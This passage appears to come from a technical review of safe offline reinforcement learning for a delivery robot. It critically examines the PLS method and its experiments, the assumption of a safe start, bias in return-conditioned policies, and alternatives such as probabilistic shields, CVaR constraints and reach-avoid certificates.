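Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with six offline methods on five tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym and four from Safety-Gymnasium, using cost limits of 20 and 40 and five runs per method. With a limit of 20, BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, BEAR-Lag on six, COptiDICE and CCAC on five each, CDT on two and CPQ on one. Only PLS stayed within the limit on every task, and it did so at both limits.

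The table gives average reward (scaled to the range in the log) and cost (as a multiple of the limit) for the three safest methods with a cost limit of 20.

| Task | CPQ | CDT | PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.47 / 2.23 | 0.41 / 0.77 |
| Car-Circle | 0.70 / 0.01 | 0.73 / 0.98 | 0.72 / 0.88 |
| Drone-Run | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.50 |
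| Drone-Circle | −0.26 / 0.14 | 0.60 / 1.12 | 0.59 / 0.90 |
| Ant-Velocity | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.36 | 0.98 / 0.82 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | −0.02 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.01 | 0.79 / 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.15 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.20 / 3.06 | 0.68 / 0.12 | 0.83 / 0.42 |

The comparison with CDT is the most useful because PLS trains its policy with CDT, using the same settings. The CDT baseline used the highest reward in the log as its target reward and the limit as its target cost. Tuning these targets reduced the cost on Ant-Circle from more than twice the limit to 23% below it, with a modest loss of reward. On Hopper-Velocity, CDT used only 12% of its cost allowance, and tuning let the robot use more of it and get more reward. On most of the other tasks, the change was small. CDT was already within the limit on seven tasks, so most of the safety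 in these results came from offline training.

With a cost limit of 40, CDT clearly exceeded it only on Ant-Run, where tuning reduced its cost from 1.10 to 0.54 times the limit and its reward from 0.72 to 0.70. PLS and CDT used the same trained policy for both limits.

These figures are again averages over runs. With the limit of 40, PLS had a cost of 0.91 on Drone-Run with a standard deviation of 0.09, and 0.93 on Car-Circle with a standard deviation of 0.06. A run with a cost only slightly above average would have exceeded the limit.

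A larger weakness of the comparison is that the baselines learned only from logged data, while PLS could also measure its policy in the environment and correct it. Wachi and colleagues left out ordinary online methods because they often violate constraints during training, and some safe-exploration methods because they need known, deterministic transitions or an emergency policy that resets the robot. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether tuning two targets is better than fine-tuning the networks, as Marvel does. On two tasks, Marvel came close to its final performance within 60 episodes, in which PLS could have made three measurements.

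The experiments also omit two simpler baselines. One would run CDT for 20 episodes, lower the target cost if the average cost was too high, and repeat. The other would keep the robot's safe starting target throughout. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the improvement required a GP.

### The assumption of a safe start

PLS assumes that the robot's first target is safe, as most methods of this kind do. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that no algorithm can solve the problem without some extra assumption, usually a known set of safe inputs.

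Wachi and colleagues call the assumption fairly mild, because people can choose a low target reward and a low target cost. In the experiments, they set the starting ranges for both targets by hand for each task. The target cost was always between 0 and 5, but the target reward was between 700 and 720 on Drone-Circle, 250 and 300 on Ant-Circle, and 2,000 and 2,400 on Walker2d-Velocity. Such specific ranges suggest some knowledge of how each policy behaves. That knowledge is easy to get in a simulator, but in a real building, the trials needed to get it would count as part of the robot's lifetime.

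A low target cost does not by itself guarantee safety, since CDT's cost on Ant-Circle was more than twice its target. Cost estimates from the company's log are unreliable, and their errors are the reason for tuning the targets online. Years of safe operation with an older navigation program would not identify a safe setting of the new policy, which PLS requires. If the first target is unsafe, the robot breaks the limit from its first episode and runs 20 episodes before the GP receives its first measurement.

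DOPE has the same requirement. Offline pretraining makes a safe starting policy much more likely, but someone still has to establish that the policy it produces is safe.

### The rule in the proof and the rule in the experiments

Wachi and colleagues set the Lipschitz constant L to 0 in their experiments. Taken literally, this would mean that the actual cost is the same at every target, so there would be nothing to tune. It also reduces the published condition for admitting a candidate z′ to u(z) ≤ b, which does not depend on z′. Once the starting target's upper bound is within the limit, every candidate on the list counts as safe, including a target cost of 100.

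The experiments probably used the simpler rule from the example above, which checks each candidate's own upper bound. The final paper does not specify the rule, and Wachi's website links to code for an earlier paper but not for this one. Fiedler and colleagues describe popular variants of SafeOpt that determine the safe set without a Lipschitz constant. Wachi and colleagues cite *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) as a precedent for setting L to 0, although that paper's safety theorem also assumes a Lipschitz constant.

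The simpler rule would also need different starting intervals. The published algorithm starts every candidate with an interval from 0 to b, and later intervals can only shrink, so every upper bound is within the limit before the robot has measured anything. The simpler rule would therefore also admit the whole list. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, only the known safe inputs start with a safe bound, and the others start with none. With a positive L, the published algorithm's starting intervals are harmless, because its rule uses only the bounds of targets already in the safe set.

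With that correction, the simpler rule has an easy proof. If every true cost lies within its interval, any candidate whose upper bound is at most b is safe, and the proof doesn't use L. So the guarantee could probably be kept, but it would be a different theorem from the paper's and would depend even more on the GP being right.

Keeping L positive would not be easy in practice. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that the two-stage algorithm explores poorly if L is too high or too low. If L is too low, the algorithm wastes measurements on inputs that are unlikely to enlarge the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues note that estimating L from data does not solve the problem, because the inputs used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

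### When the model of cost is wrong

The safety guarantee holds only if the confidence intervals are valid, which depends on the prior mean, the kernel and the multiplier α. Most implementations of SafeOpt replace the theoretical α with a constant between 2 and 4. When Fiedler and colleagues used a constant of 2 on a randomly generated function, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

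PLS has a proper formula for its multiplier, but Wachi and colleagues treat the cost curve as a random draw from the GP, an assumption SafeOpt's theory does not make. The 4.0 in PLS is enough only because this assumption makes extreme curves unlikely. For a fixed unknown function, a valid multiplier has to include the function's norm, which is larger for functions that vary more, as measured by the kernel. In a related test by Fiedler and colleagues, the functions had a norm of 10, so their formula would give a multiplier above 10. If the true cost curve has a sharp rise that the kernel makes improbable, the multiplier in PLS may be too small to keep the robot away from it.

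Using the norm instead would exchange one problem for another. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no way to derive a bound on the norm from what they know about a system. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates an upper bound from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Fiedler and colleagues propose to dispense with the norm and rely only on L and on a limit to the measurement error:

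measured cost + largest possible error + L × distance ≤ b

If the measured cost is 12, the error is at most 2 and L is 1.5, every target within a distance of 4 is safe under a limit of 20. This calculation suits a controller whose sensors have known accuracy. It would suit the delivery robot less well, because the cost of a 1,000-step episode can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, so the largest possible error of a 20-episode average is far above the limit.

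The prior matters most where the robot has no data. The GP formula in the PLS paper corresponds to a prior mean of zero, and the experiments used a prior variance of 1 for cost, but the list of settings doesn't include the units. If Wachi and colleagues put the costs into the GP in their original units, a target far from all measurements would have a predicted cost of 0 and an upper bound of about 4, so the robot would treat it as safe. If they first divided the costs by the limit, the upper bound would be about four times the limit, and the robot would avoid the target. It is safer to start from a pessimistic prior, such as the mean of 20 in the example.

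Averages of 20 episodes can also make the GP's predictions wrong if accidents are rare but severe. Suppose that with some target, the robot has a cost of 2 in most episodes, but in one out of 25 it gets stuck against a wall and has a cost of 500. Its expected cost is 21.9, over the limit of 20. But there is a 44% chance that 20 episodes include no such accident, in which case the measured cost is 2. Errors like this are far from normally distributed, and the GP would assign low uncertainty to a prediction that is badly wrong.

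Even if every premise holds, the theorem bounds only the expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. PLS also repeats the same target for at least 20 episodes before reconsidering it. A company that needs every episode to stay within the limit would have to give the GP a different measure, such as the share of episodes over the limit.

Wachi and colleagues report that PLS was safe in most, but not all, deployments during the search and recovered quickly after a violation. They point out that the guarantee is probabilistic and that an accurate GP is not always feasible. One unsafe target is enough to break lifetime safety, however quickly the robot recovers. The paper gives neither the number of failures nor the value of Δ, so it is impossible to judge from the paper whether the failures fit the theorem. If there was one search for each combination of task, limit and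 run, there were 90 searches, and with Δ = 0.05 the theorem would allow up to 4.5 of them, on average, to include an unsafe target.

### The ceiling of a frozen policy

Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that PLS finds nearly the best targets, but even the best targets may not give nearly the best policy. If no driver in the log ever took the empty side corridor, the policy has no examples of that route to imitate, and no pair of targets will make the delivery robot find the shortcut.

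Freezing the policy can reduce the final reward by an amount that depends on the log. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, CDT came close to Marvel's final reward on two tasks without any online learning, so freezing a good policy would have sacrificed little reward there. The loss could be much larger with a narrow log. Tuning the targets also cannot remove a dangerous habit, such as cutting a particular corner, if the habit appears at every target. It can only find targets at which the habit does little harm.

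Han, Kim and Lee, in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, also adapt a frozen policy to its surroundings. They start from a pretrained transformer of the same family as CDT and try to make it safer at deployment without fine-tuning its weights. However, the robot still depends on what the transformer learned from the log.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) addresses the problem that PLS leaves open. Its method, SOOPER, also starts with a conservative policy, which can come from logged data or a simulator, but keeps that policy as a fallback while training a new one. The robot learns a model of its environment, along with how uncertain that model is. If an action might be unsafe under a pessimistic reading of the model, the conservative policy takes over.

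The new policy trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the conservative policy would have to step in. It receives no further reward after an episode ends, so it learns to avoid such situations if it can earn more by other safe routes. Wendl and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe throughout learning and that its policy converges to an optimal one, which PLS cannot guarantee. But their method needs an accurate model of how the whole environment responds to the robot's actions, whereas PLS has to model only how two totals depend on two targets. Both methods need a policy that is safe from the start.

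## What risk remains when the environment is random

A robot that starts with a safe policy can still hit someone in a corridor, because people do not always behave the same way. More data can reduce the risk that comes from what the robot does not know, but not the risk that comes from chance in the environment.

### Ignorance and chance

Suppose that in one of every hundred passes at normal speed, a person steps into the robot's path too late for it to brake. The robot can estimate this rate with a standard error of about one percentage point from 100 logged passes, or about 0.1 percentage points from 10,000. But even with the better estimate, the next pass at normal speed still carries a 1% chance of a collision. The robot can only use the estimate to choose an action with a different risk, such as passing more slowly or waiting until the person has gone.

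Whether an event is random to a robot depends partly on what the robot can sense. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that many real tasks, such as driving a car, are random either inherently or because the agent sees only part of the situation. For example, a robot with only a camera can't tell that someone is about to come through a closed door, so the person's arrival is random to it. With a sensor on the door, the robot could know that the person was coming.

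The definition of lifetime safety uses expected cost, which averages over the environment's randomness. The failure probability Δ covers the risk from incomplete knowledge of the environment, such as when the logged data is unrepresentative.

### How small risks add up

If each episode has an independent chance p of at least one unsafe step, then

chance of at least one unsafe step in K episodes = 1 − (1 − p)^K

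If each episode independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 10% after 100 episodes, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. To keep that chance at 5% over 1,000 episodes, the chance per episode has to be about one in 20,000. A robot that makes ten rounds a day for ten years runs 36,500 episodes, so its chance per episode has to be about one in 700,000 to stay at 5%.

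Risk from randomness accumulates over episodes because each episode is a new draw, but risk from ignorance does not. Suppose that one log in a thousand is so misleading that the policy trained on it acts unsafely in every episode, while policies trained on the other logs never do. Before training, the chance of an unsafe step in any given episode is again 0.1%. The chance of at least one unsafe step over 1,000 episodes is also 0.1%, because all the episodes share one policy.

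Testing can hardly establish that such a risk is low enough. If the probability p of an unsafe step in an episode were 0.1%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 episodes. It therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without an unsafe step to rule out a higher p with 95% confidence. Ruling out a p above one in 700,000 takes about two million such episodes, or more than 500 years at ten a day.

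### Luck mistaken for skill

Randomness causes a further problem for return-conditioned policies such as CDT, which imitate the logged behaviour that achieved a requested total. Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel by two roads. The short road has a cost of 0 in nine trips out of ten and 100 in the tenth, so its expected cost is 10. The long road always has a cost of 2. In a log with 50 trips on each road, the 45 trips with a cost of 0 all took the short road. An operator who asks for a cost of 0 gets the short road every time, at five times the expected cost of the long road.

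The formula for what such a policy learns, given unlimited data, appears in Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*:

π(action | state, target) = β(action | state) × P(target | state, action) / P(target | state)

Here β is the behaviour policy, and the probabilities on the right describe how often logged behaviour reached the target. For the short road and a target of 0, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.45 = 1, because it counts only the lucky trips. A cost critic averages over all 50 trips on each road, so its cost estimate would be lower for the long road.

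Even slight randomness can make a return-conditioned policy choose a much worse action. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, one action always earns slightly less than 1, while the other rarely earns 1 and otherwise earns nothing. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses the second action, even though its reward averages close to 0.

Choosing the target more carefully solves the two-road problem, since a target cost of 2 selects the long road. In another of their examples, adapted here to the robot, no target works. Suppose the log contains 100 careful trips and 900 reckless ones, and 90 trips in each group were collision-free. Half of the 180 collision-free trips were then reckless, so a policy whose target is no collisions drives recklessly half the time. It collides in 50% of its trips, compared with 10% for a policy that is always careful. Setting the target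 to a collision would make it drive recklessly more often.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound how far the policy can fall short of the best one. Part of their bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of logged trajectories, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Another part comes from randomness in the environment and does not depend on the amount of data. It vanishes in a deterministic environment, where a policy trained on unlimited data and given the right target matches the best policy, provided that some logged trajectories achieved that target.

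Paster and colleagues found the same insensitivity to data in an experiment. On a version of the sliding puzzle 2048, their return-conditioned transformer did no better with five million frames than with 5% of them. Their repair, ESPER, changes the totals attached to the logged trajectories in three stages:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into groups. Another network tries to predict each next state from the history, the action and the group. The sorting network learns to make the group useless for this prediction while keeping it informative about the agent's actions.
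2. ESPER estimates the average return of each group.
3. A policy trains on the log with these averages in place of the returns that the trajectories actually achieved.

In the two-road example, knowing that a trip belongs to a group of "lucky short trips" would help predict that no accident follows, so training breaks up that group. All the short trips then get a label of 10 and all the long ones a label of 2, so the operator can no longer mistake the short road for an accident-free one.

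The table gives average scores over three training runs, and the best possible score is 1. CQL is an offline method with a pessimistic critic. In the gambling task, one action always earns 1, while the other two are gambles that lose on average. The opponent in Connect Four plays partly at random.

| Task | Return-conditioned transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
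| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about the transformer's average return in Connect Four, which the text puts at 0.2 at most, but ESPER did better on either figure. However, Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on rewards, not costs, and they warn that it may fail where a network cannot predict the next state reasonably well, which could easily be true of a corridor full of people. ESPER's adversarial training is also sensitive to its settings.

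### The near-determinism assumption in PLS

PLS, which tunes the targets of a frozen CDT policy, inherits this weakness. Wachi and colleagues justify its model of the cost curve by assuming that the environment is nearly deterministic. In the simplest version, every action in every state has one usual outcome, and anything else happens with probability at most ε. This assumption bounds the bias, which is the gap between the requested total and the average total that an ideal return-conditioned policy achieves.

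Let H be the number of steps in an episode, with a cost of at most 1 per step. Let η measure how densely the totals of the logged episodes cluster around the target, judged from the start of an episode. C is the highest such density at any point in any episode, or 1 if that is larger. The derivation goes as follows:

1. At any point in an episode, the policy has a remaining target and an expected remaining total. The gap between them is at most H.
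2. If a step has its usual outcome, the target falls by exactly what the robot received, so the step adds nothing to the gap.
3. A surprise can add to the gap in two ways. The robot may meet one itself, or the logged episodes it imitates may have reached the target only because of one. Each of these has probability at most ε and adds at most H. The proof weights every gap by the density of the target at that point, which is at most C, so one step adds at most 2 × C × H × ε.
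4. Over H steps, this comes to 2 × C × H² × ε.
5. The gap at the start has weight η, so dividing by η gives the bias itself.

The result is

bias ≤ 2 × C × H² × ε / η

C is a maximum over points that include the start of an episode, so C/η is at least 1. With H = 200 and ε = 0.001, the bound is at least 2 × 40,000 × 0.001 = 80, four times a cost limit of 20. Yet this environment is not very random, since about 82% of its episodes contain no surprise. Even in the best case, where C/η = 1, the bound would fall to 2 only if surprises were as rare as one in 40,000 steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, the bound is at least 2,000, twice the highest possible cost.

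The bound also requires the total cost to have a smooth density, which it lacks when every step costs exactly 0 or 1, because the total is then a whole number. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound does allow whole numbers. If each safe step earns a reward of 1, a shortfall in reward equals an excess in cost, and their formula gives a bound of at least 3 × H² × ε = 120 for the same example.

None of this proves that PLS is unsafe. The bound assumes that a surprise can change the total by as much as H, but a person who steps left instead of right usually changes it very little. More importantly, PLS measures the cost that each tested target leads to, so a bias in that cost shows up in the measurements. If the target cost were 0 and the robot took the short road for 20 trips, it would have two accidents on average and a measured cost of 10.

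The correction is imperfect because a rare accident may not occur in 20 trips, which here has a 12% chance of happening. The bias can also make the first target unsafe. With a cost limit of 5, a target of 0 selects the short road and breaks the limit, while a target of 2 is safe even though it looks less cautious.

Experiments on PLS provide little evidence about such cases. Four of the nine tasks involve locomotion in the MuJoCo simulator, and Paster and colleagues describe tasks of this kind as deterministic or nearly so.

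### Average cost and rare disasters

A limit on a policy's expected cost permits rare disasters, even when the estimate of that cost is exact. Suppose a policy has no cost in 90% of its episodes and a cost of 50 in 9%. In the remaining 1%, the robot pins someone against a wall for the whole episode, at a cost of 1,000. The expected cost is 0.09 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.5, well within a limit of 25.

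Other constraints limit different properties of the same distribution. A chance constraint limits how often the cost may exceed b. A conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. An almost-sure constraint requires the cost to stay within b with probability 1.

| Constraint, with b = 25 | Value for this policy | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
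| Expected cost at most b | 14.5 | Yes |
| Cost above b in at most 10% of episodes | 10% | Yes |
| Cost above b in at most 5% of episodes | 10% | No |
| CVaR of the worst 5% at most b | 240 | No |
| Cost at most b with probability 1 | Up to 1,000 | No |

The CVaR is 240 because the worst 5% of episodes consist of the 1% with a cost of 1,000 and another 4% with a cost of 50. If the disaster cost 100 instead of 1,000, the CVaR would fall to 60, but the result of the chance constraint would not change. A CVaR constraint is also stricter than the chance constraint. If the worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of at most 25, then at most 5% of episodes can exceed 25, and the expected cost is within the limit too.

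CVaR can still miss a disaster that is rare enough. If one episode in 100,000 had a cost of 1,000 and every other episode had a cost of zero, the average cost of the worst 5% would be 0.2, almost the same as with no disaster. Only the almost-sure constraint would rule out this disaster, even if it occurred in one episode in a billion.

Wachi and colleagues show in their survey that the almost-sure limit on an episode's total cost amounts to a limit on each step. If the robot has accumulated a cost of 20 against a limit of 25, the next step may add at most 5, and so on until the episode ends. The robot can check this rule at each step but cannot always obey it, because once it is stuck against someone, every further step may add to the cost. They also note that almost-sure constraints usually reduce reward.

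For a robot with a destination, another way to pose the problem is to ask how likely it is to reach the goal without ever entering an unsafe state, which is called the reach-avoid probability. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that methods based on chance constraints or CVaR usually limit the risk in an accumulated total and do not address this probability directly.

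### A shield computed from the log

A probabilistic shield blocks actions that make the probability of reaching the goal while avoiding unsafe states too low. Earlier shields needed a model of every danger in the environment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (May 2026) compute one from logged data in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

Their method first counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. It then puts an interval around each estimated probability:

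margin = √( ln(2 / δ_T) / (2 × N) )

N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state, and δ_T is the permitted chance that this interval misses the true value. The method divides a total failure chance of 10% equally among all possible transitions, so δ_T is 0.0001 if there are 1,000 of them. If a person stepped into the robot's path in 1% of the logged passes, the upper end of the interval is about 23% after 100 passes, 3.2% after 10,000 and 1.2% after a million. More data shrink the margin due to uncertainty about the true probability, but the 1% risk remains.

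The method next finds the worst reach-avoid probability that fits all the intervals, assuming the robot takes the safest actions afterwards. The shield permits an action only if the resulting chance of failure is below a threshold θ. Galesloot and colleagues set θ to 20% on three of their test problems and 1% on the fourth. Finally, an offline algorithm improves on the behaviour policy using only permitted actions. Where the log has too few examples, the algorithm falls back on the behaviour policy with the blocked actions removed.

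With 90% confidence, every permitted action leaves the robot a way to keep its chance of failure within θ. This is weaker than a limit on the risk of the whole trip, because the shield does not count risks the robot has already taken. Suppose the robot passes ten doorways, and at each it can wait safely or take a shortcut with a 19% chance of a collision. With θ at 20%, the shield permits every shortcut, because the robot could wait safely at all later doorways. A robot that takes all ten shortcuts has an 88% chance of a collision. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out past risk to keep the calculation tractable.

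The guarantee also depends on information that isn't in the log. Someone has to list the unsafe states and the goals, and specify which transitions are possible. Every state must also have at least one action that passes the threshold. In a state without one, the method permits the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer holds there.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, on problems ranging from a boat near a waterfall, with 26 states, to a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000. The shield helped most when the logs were small. In Pacman, the average of the ten worst runs (the 1% CVaR) with a shield was better than the average of all runs without one, at every log size. Each run produces a policy scored by its expected return, so the 1% CVaR reflects unlucky logs rather than unlucky episodes, and a policy could score well on it and still have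 a rare disaster.

Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the return and do not report how often the policies reached unsafe states. Only unsafe states bring a negative reward, so a policy with a negative average return must sometimes reach them. Policies with a positive average may also reach them. On randomly generated problems, the average returns of shielded policies began slightly below zero with small logs. The researchers explain that many actions there carry some risk of leading to a trap, so a completely safe policy may not exist. On some problems, a larger log made the shielded behaviour policy perform worse, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the same threshold.

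### Planning for safety until the end of the episode

A robot can choose a safe action at every step and still enter a dead end. To prevent this, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, present LoBiSaRL, an algorithm that requires at every step that

Pr( all steps from now to the end of the episode are safe ) ≥ 1 − δ

LoBiSaRL learns online without knowing the transition probabilities, and after each step it observes only whether the step was safe. It fits a statistical model, similar to logistic regression, that gives each pair of state and action a safety score. It takes a pessimistic estimate of the current score and subtracts the most the score could fall by the end of the episode. Some of that fall is unavoidable because of random movement. The rest depends on how far the robot departs from a known conservative policy, such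 as driving at a low constant speed.

Suppose a score of 6.9 corresponds to a 99.9% chance that a step is safe, the current estimate is 9, and 20 steps remain. If random movement can lower the score by 0.05 per step, 1 point is unavoidable. The robot has 9 − 1 − 6.9 = 1.1 points left to spend on departures from the conservative policy. If every step is safe with probability 99.9%, all 20 are safe with probability 98%. (The theorem prints a different formula for δ, apparently a misprint, since it would make the guarantee nearly empty.)

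δ is the chance of an unsafe step in a single episode even if the model is right. As in the shield, a separate failure probability covers errors in the model. Because δ applies to each episode, the risk still adds up over thousands of episodes.

The assumptions are demanding. The features that determine safety must be known, and similar states and actions must have similar features. Under the conservative policy, no random outcome may move the state by more than a fixed distance in one step. A door opening in front of the robot could break this last condition, because the state would change abruptly even though the robot had barely moved.

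Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated grid worlds where the agent moves in its intended direction 80% of the time. Rewards in the table are relative to those of an agent that ignores safety.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Random actions | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checks only the current step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
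| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Planning ahead reduced unsafe actions from 3.3 to zero compared with checking only the current step, but it also reduced reward by about 12%. Even with no unsafe actions in 100 grids, the agent could still act unsafely in up to 3% of such grids, at 95% confidence. A small grid is also much simpler than a building.

### Certificates for the whole trip

A shield checks single actions, while a reach-avoid probability certificate covers an entire trip under one policy. Pan and colleagues define the certificate as a function whose value at the starting state never exceeds the true reach-avoid probability. If that value is 0.95, the robot reaches its goal safely at least 95% of the time. They use the certificate to train policies that reduce energy use or other running costs while keeping the reach-avoid probability above a required level.

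A simple certificate has the value 1 at the goal and 0 in unsafe states. In any other state, its value is

v(state) = γ × E[ v(next state) ]

Without the discount factor γ, this value would be the reach-avoid probability itself. The discount makes the equation easier to solve but weakens the certificate on long trips. For a robot that always arrives safely after exactly 200 steps, γ = 0.99 gives a value of 0.99^200, or about 13%, which is valid but nearly useless as a certificate. To certify 99% for this robot, γ would have to be about 0.99995.

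This certificate also provides little feedback during training, because its value changes only when the robot reaches the goal. Pan and colleagues add a signal that varies away from the goal, but the discount weakens their version in the same way. They therefore estimate the average discount over successful trips and divide by it. In the example, 13% divided by 13% gives the correct 100%. In general, though, the division relies on an approximation, so the result estimates the probability and is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. In their simulations, policies trained with this estimate had lower running costs and reached their goals safely more often than policies trained with rival methods.

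*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) instead bounds the probability of success within a fixed number of steps, which suits a delivery with a deadline.

Certificates are also hard to find for neural network policies. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes a common procedure that alternates between learning a candidate and checking it for counterexamples. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive, and the policy may still be safe. Each certificate applies to only one policy, so a robot would need a new certificate after every policy update. This is an argument for freezing the policy, as PLS does.

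### When zero violations is impossible

Let p be the lowest chance of an unsafe step per episode that any policy can achieve. If p is above zero, no learner can avoid unsafe steps forever, even with complete knowledge of the environment, because its chance of taking at least one over K episodes is no lower than 1 − (1 − p)^K. The robot is in this situation if every route passes a door from which someone can run out within its stopping distance. Parking the robot might bring p to zero, but it would then deliver no parcels, and p would stay above zero if people could trip over the parked robot.

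A learner may also be unable to guarantee zero violations even when a safe policy exists. Suppose two buildings look identical in the log, but turning left at the first junction sends the robot down a staircase in one, and turning right does so in the other. If the robot has to turn, and turns left with probability q, it falls with probability q in the first building and 1 − q in the second, so its chance of falling is at least 50% in one of them. No algorithm can avoid this without further information, such as a known safe action.

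Finite data alone cannot guarantee zero risk. An outcome that never occurred in 10,000 logged attempts may still have a probability of up to about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Treating it as impossible requires knowledge beyond the data, which is why Galesloot and colleagues need the list of possible transitions. For similar reasons, Wachi and colleagues guarantee safety only with high probability in LoBiSaRL, and they call an almost-sure guarantee extremely difficult when transitions and dangers are unknown. The method in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) does not apply if there are unsafe states and the required probability is exactly 1, but this restriction comes from how the paper defines its certificate and does not prove that such a guarantee is impossible.

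The zero-violation theorems for DOPE are consistent with these limits because they restrict only expected cost, which allows unsafe steps when the cost limit is above zero. To avoid all unsafe steps, the robot must start in a state where at least one action is safe under every possible outcome and always leads to another such state. It must also know which actions these are before it tries them. A slow robot that can always stop within the distance it can see may meet these conditions if people never walk into it.
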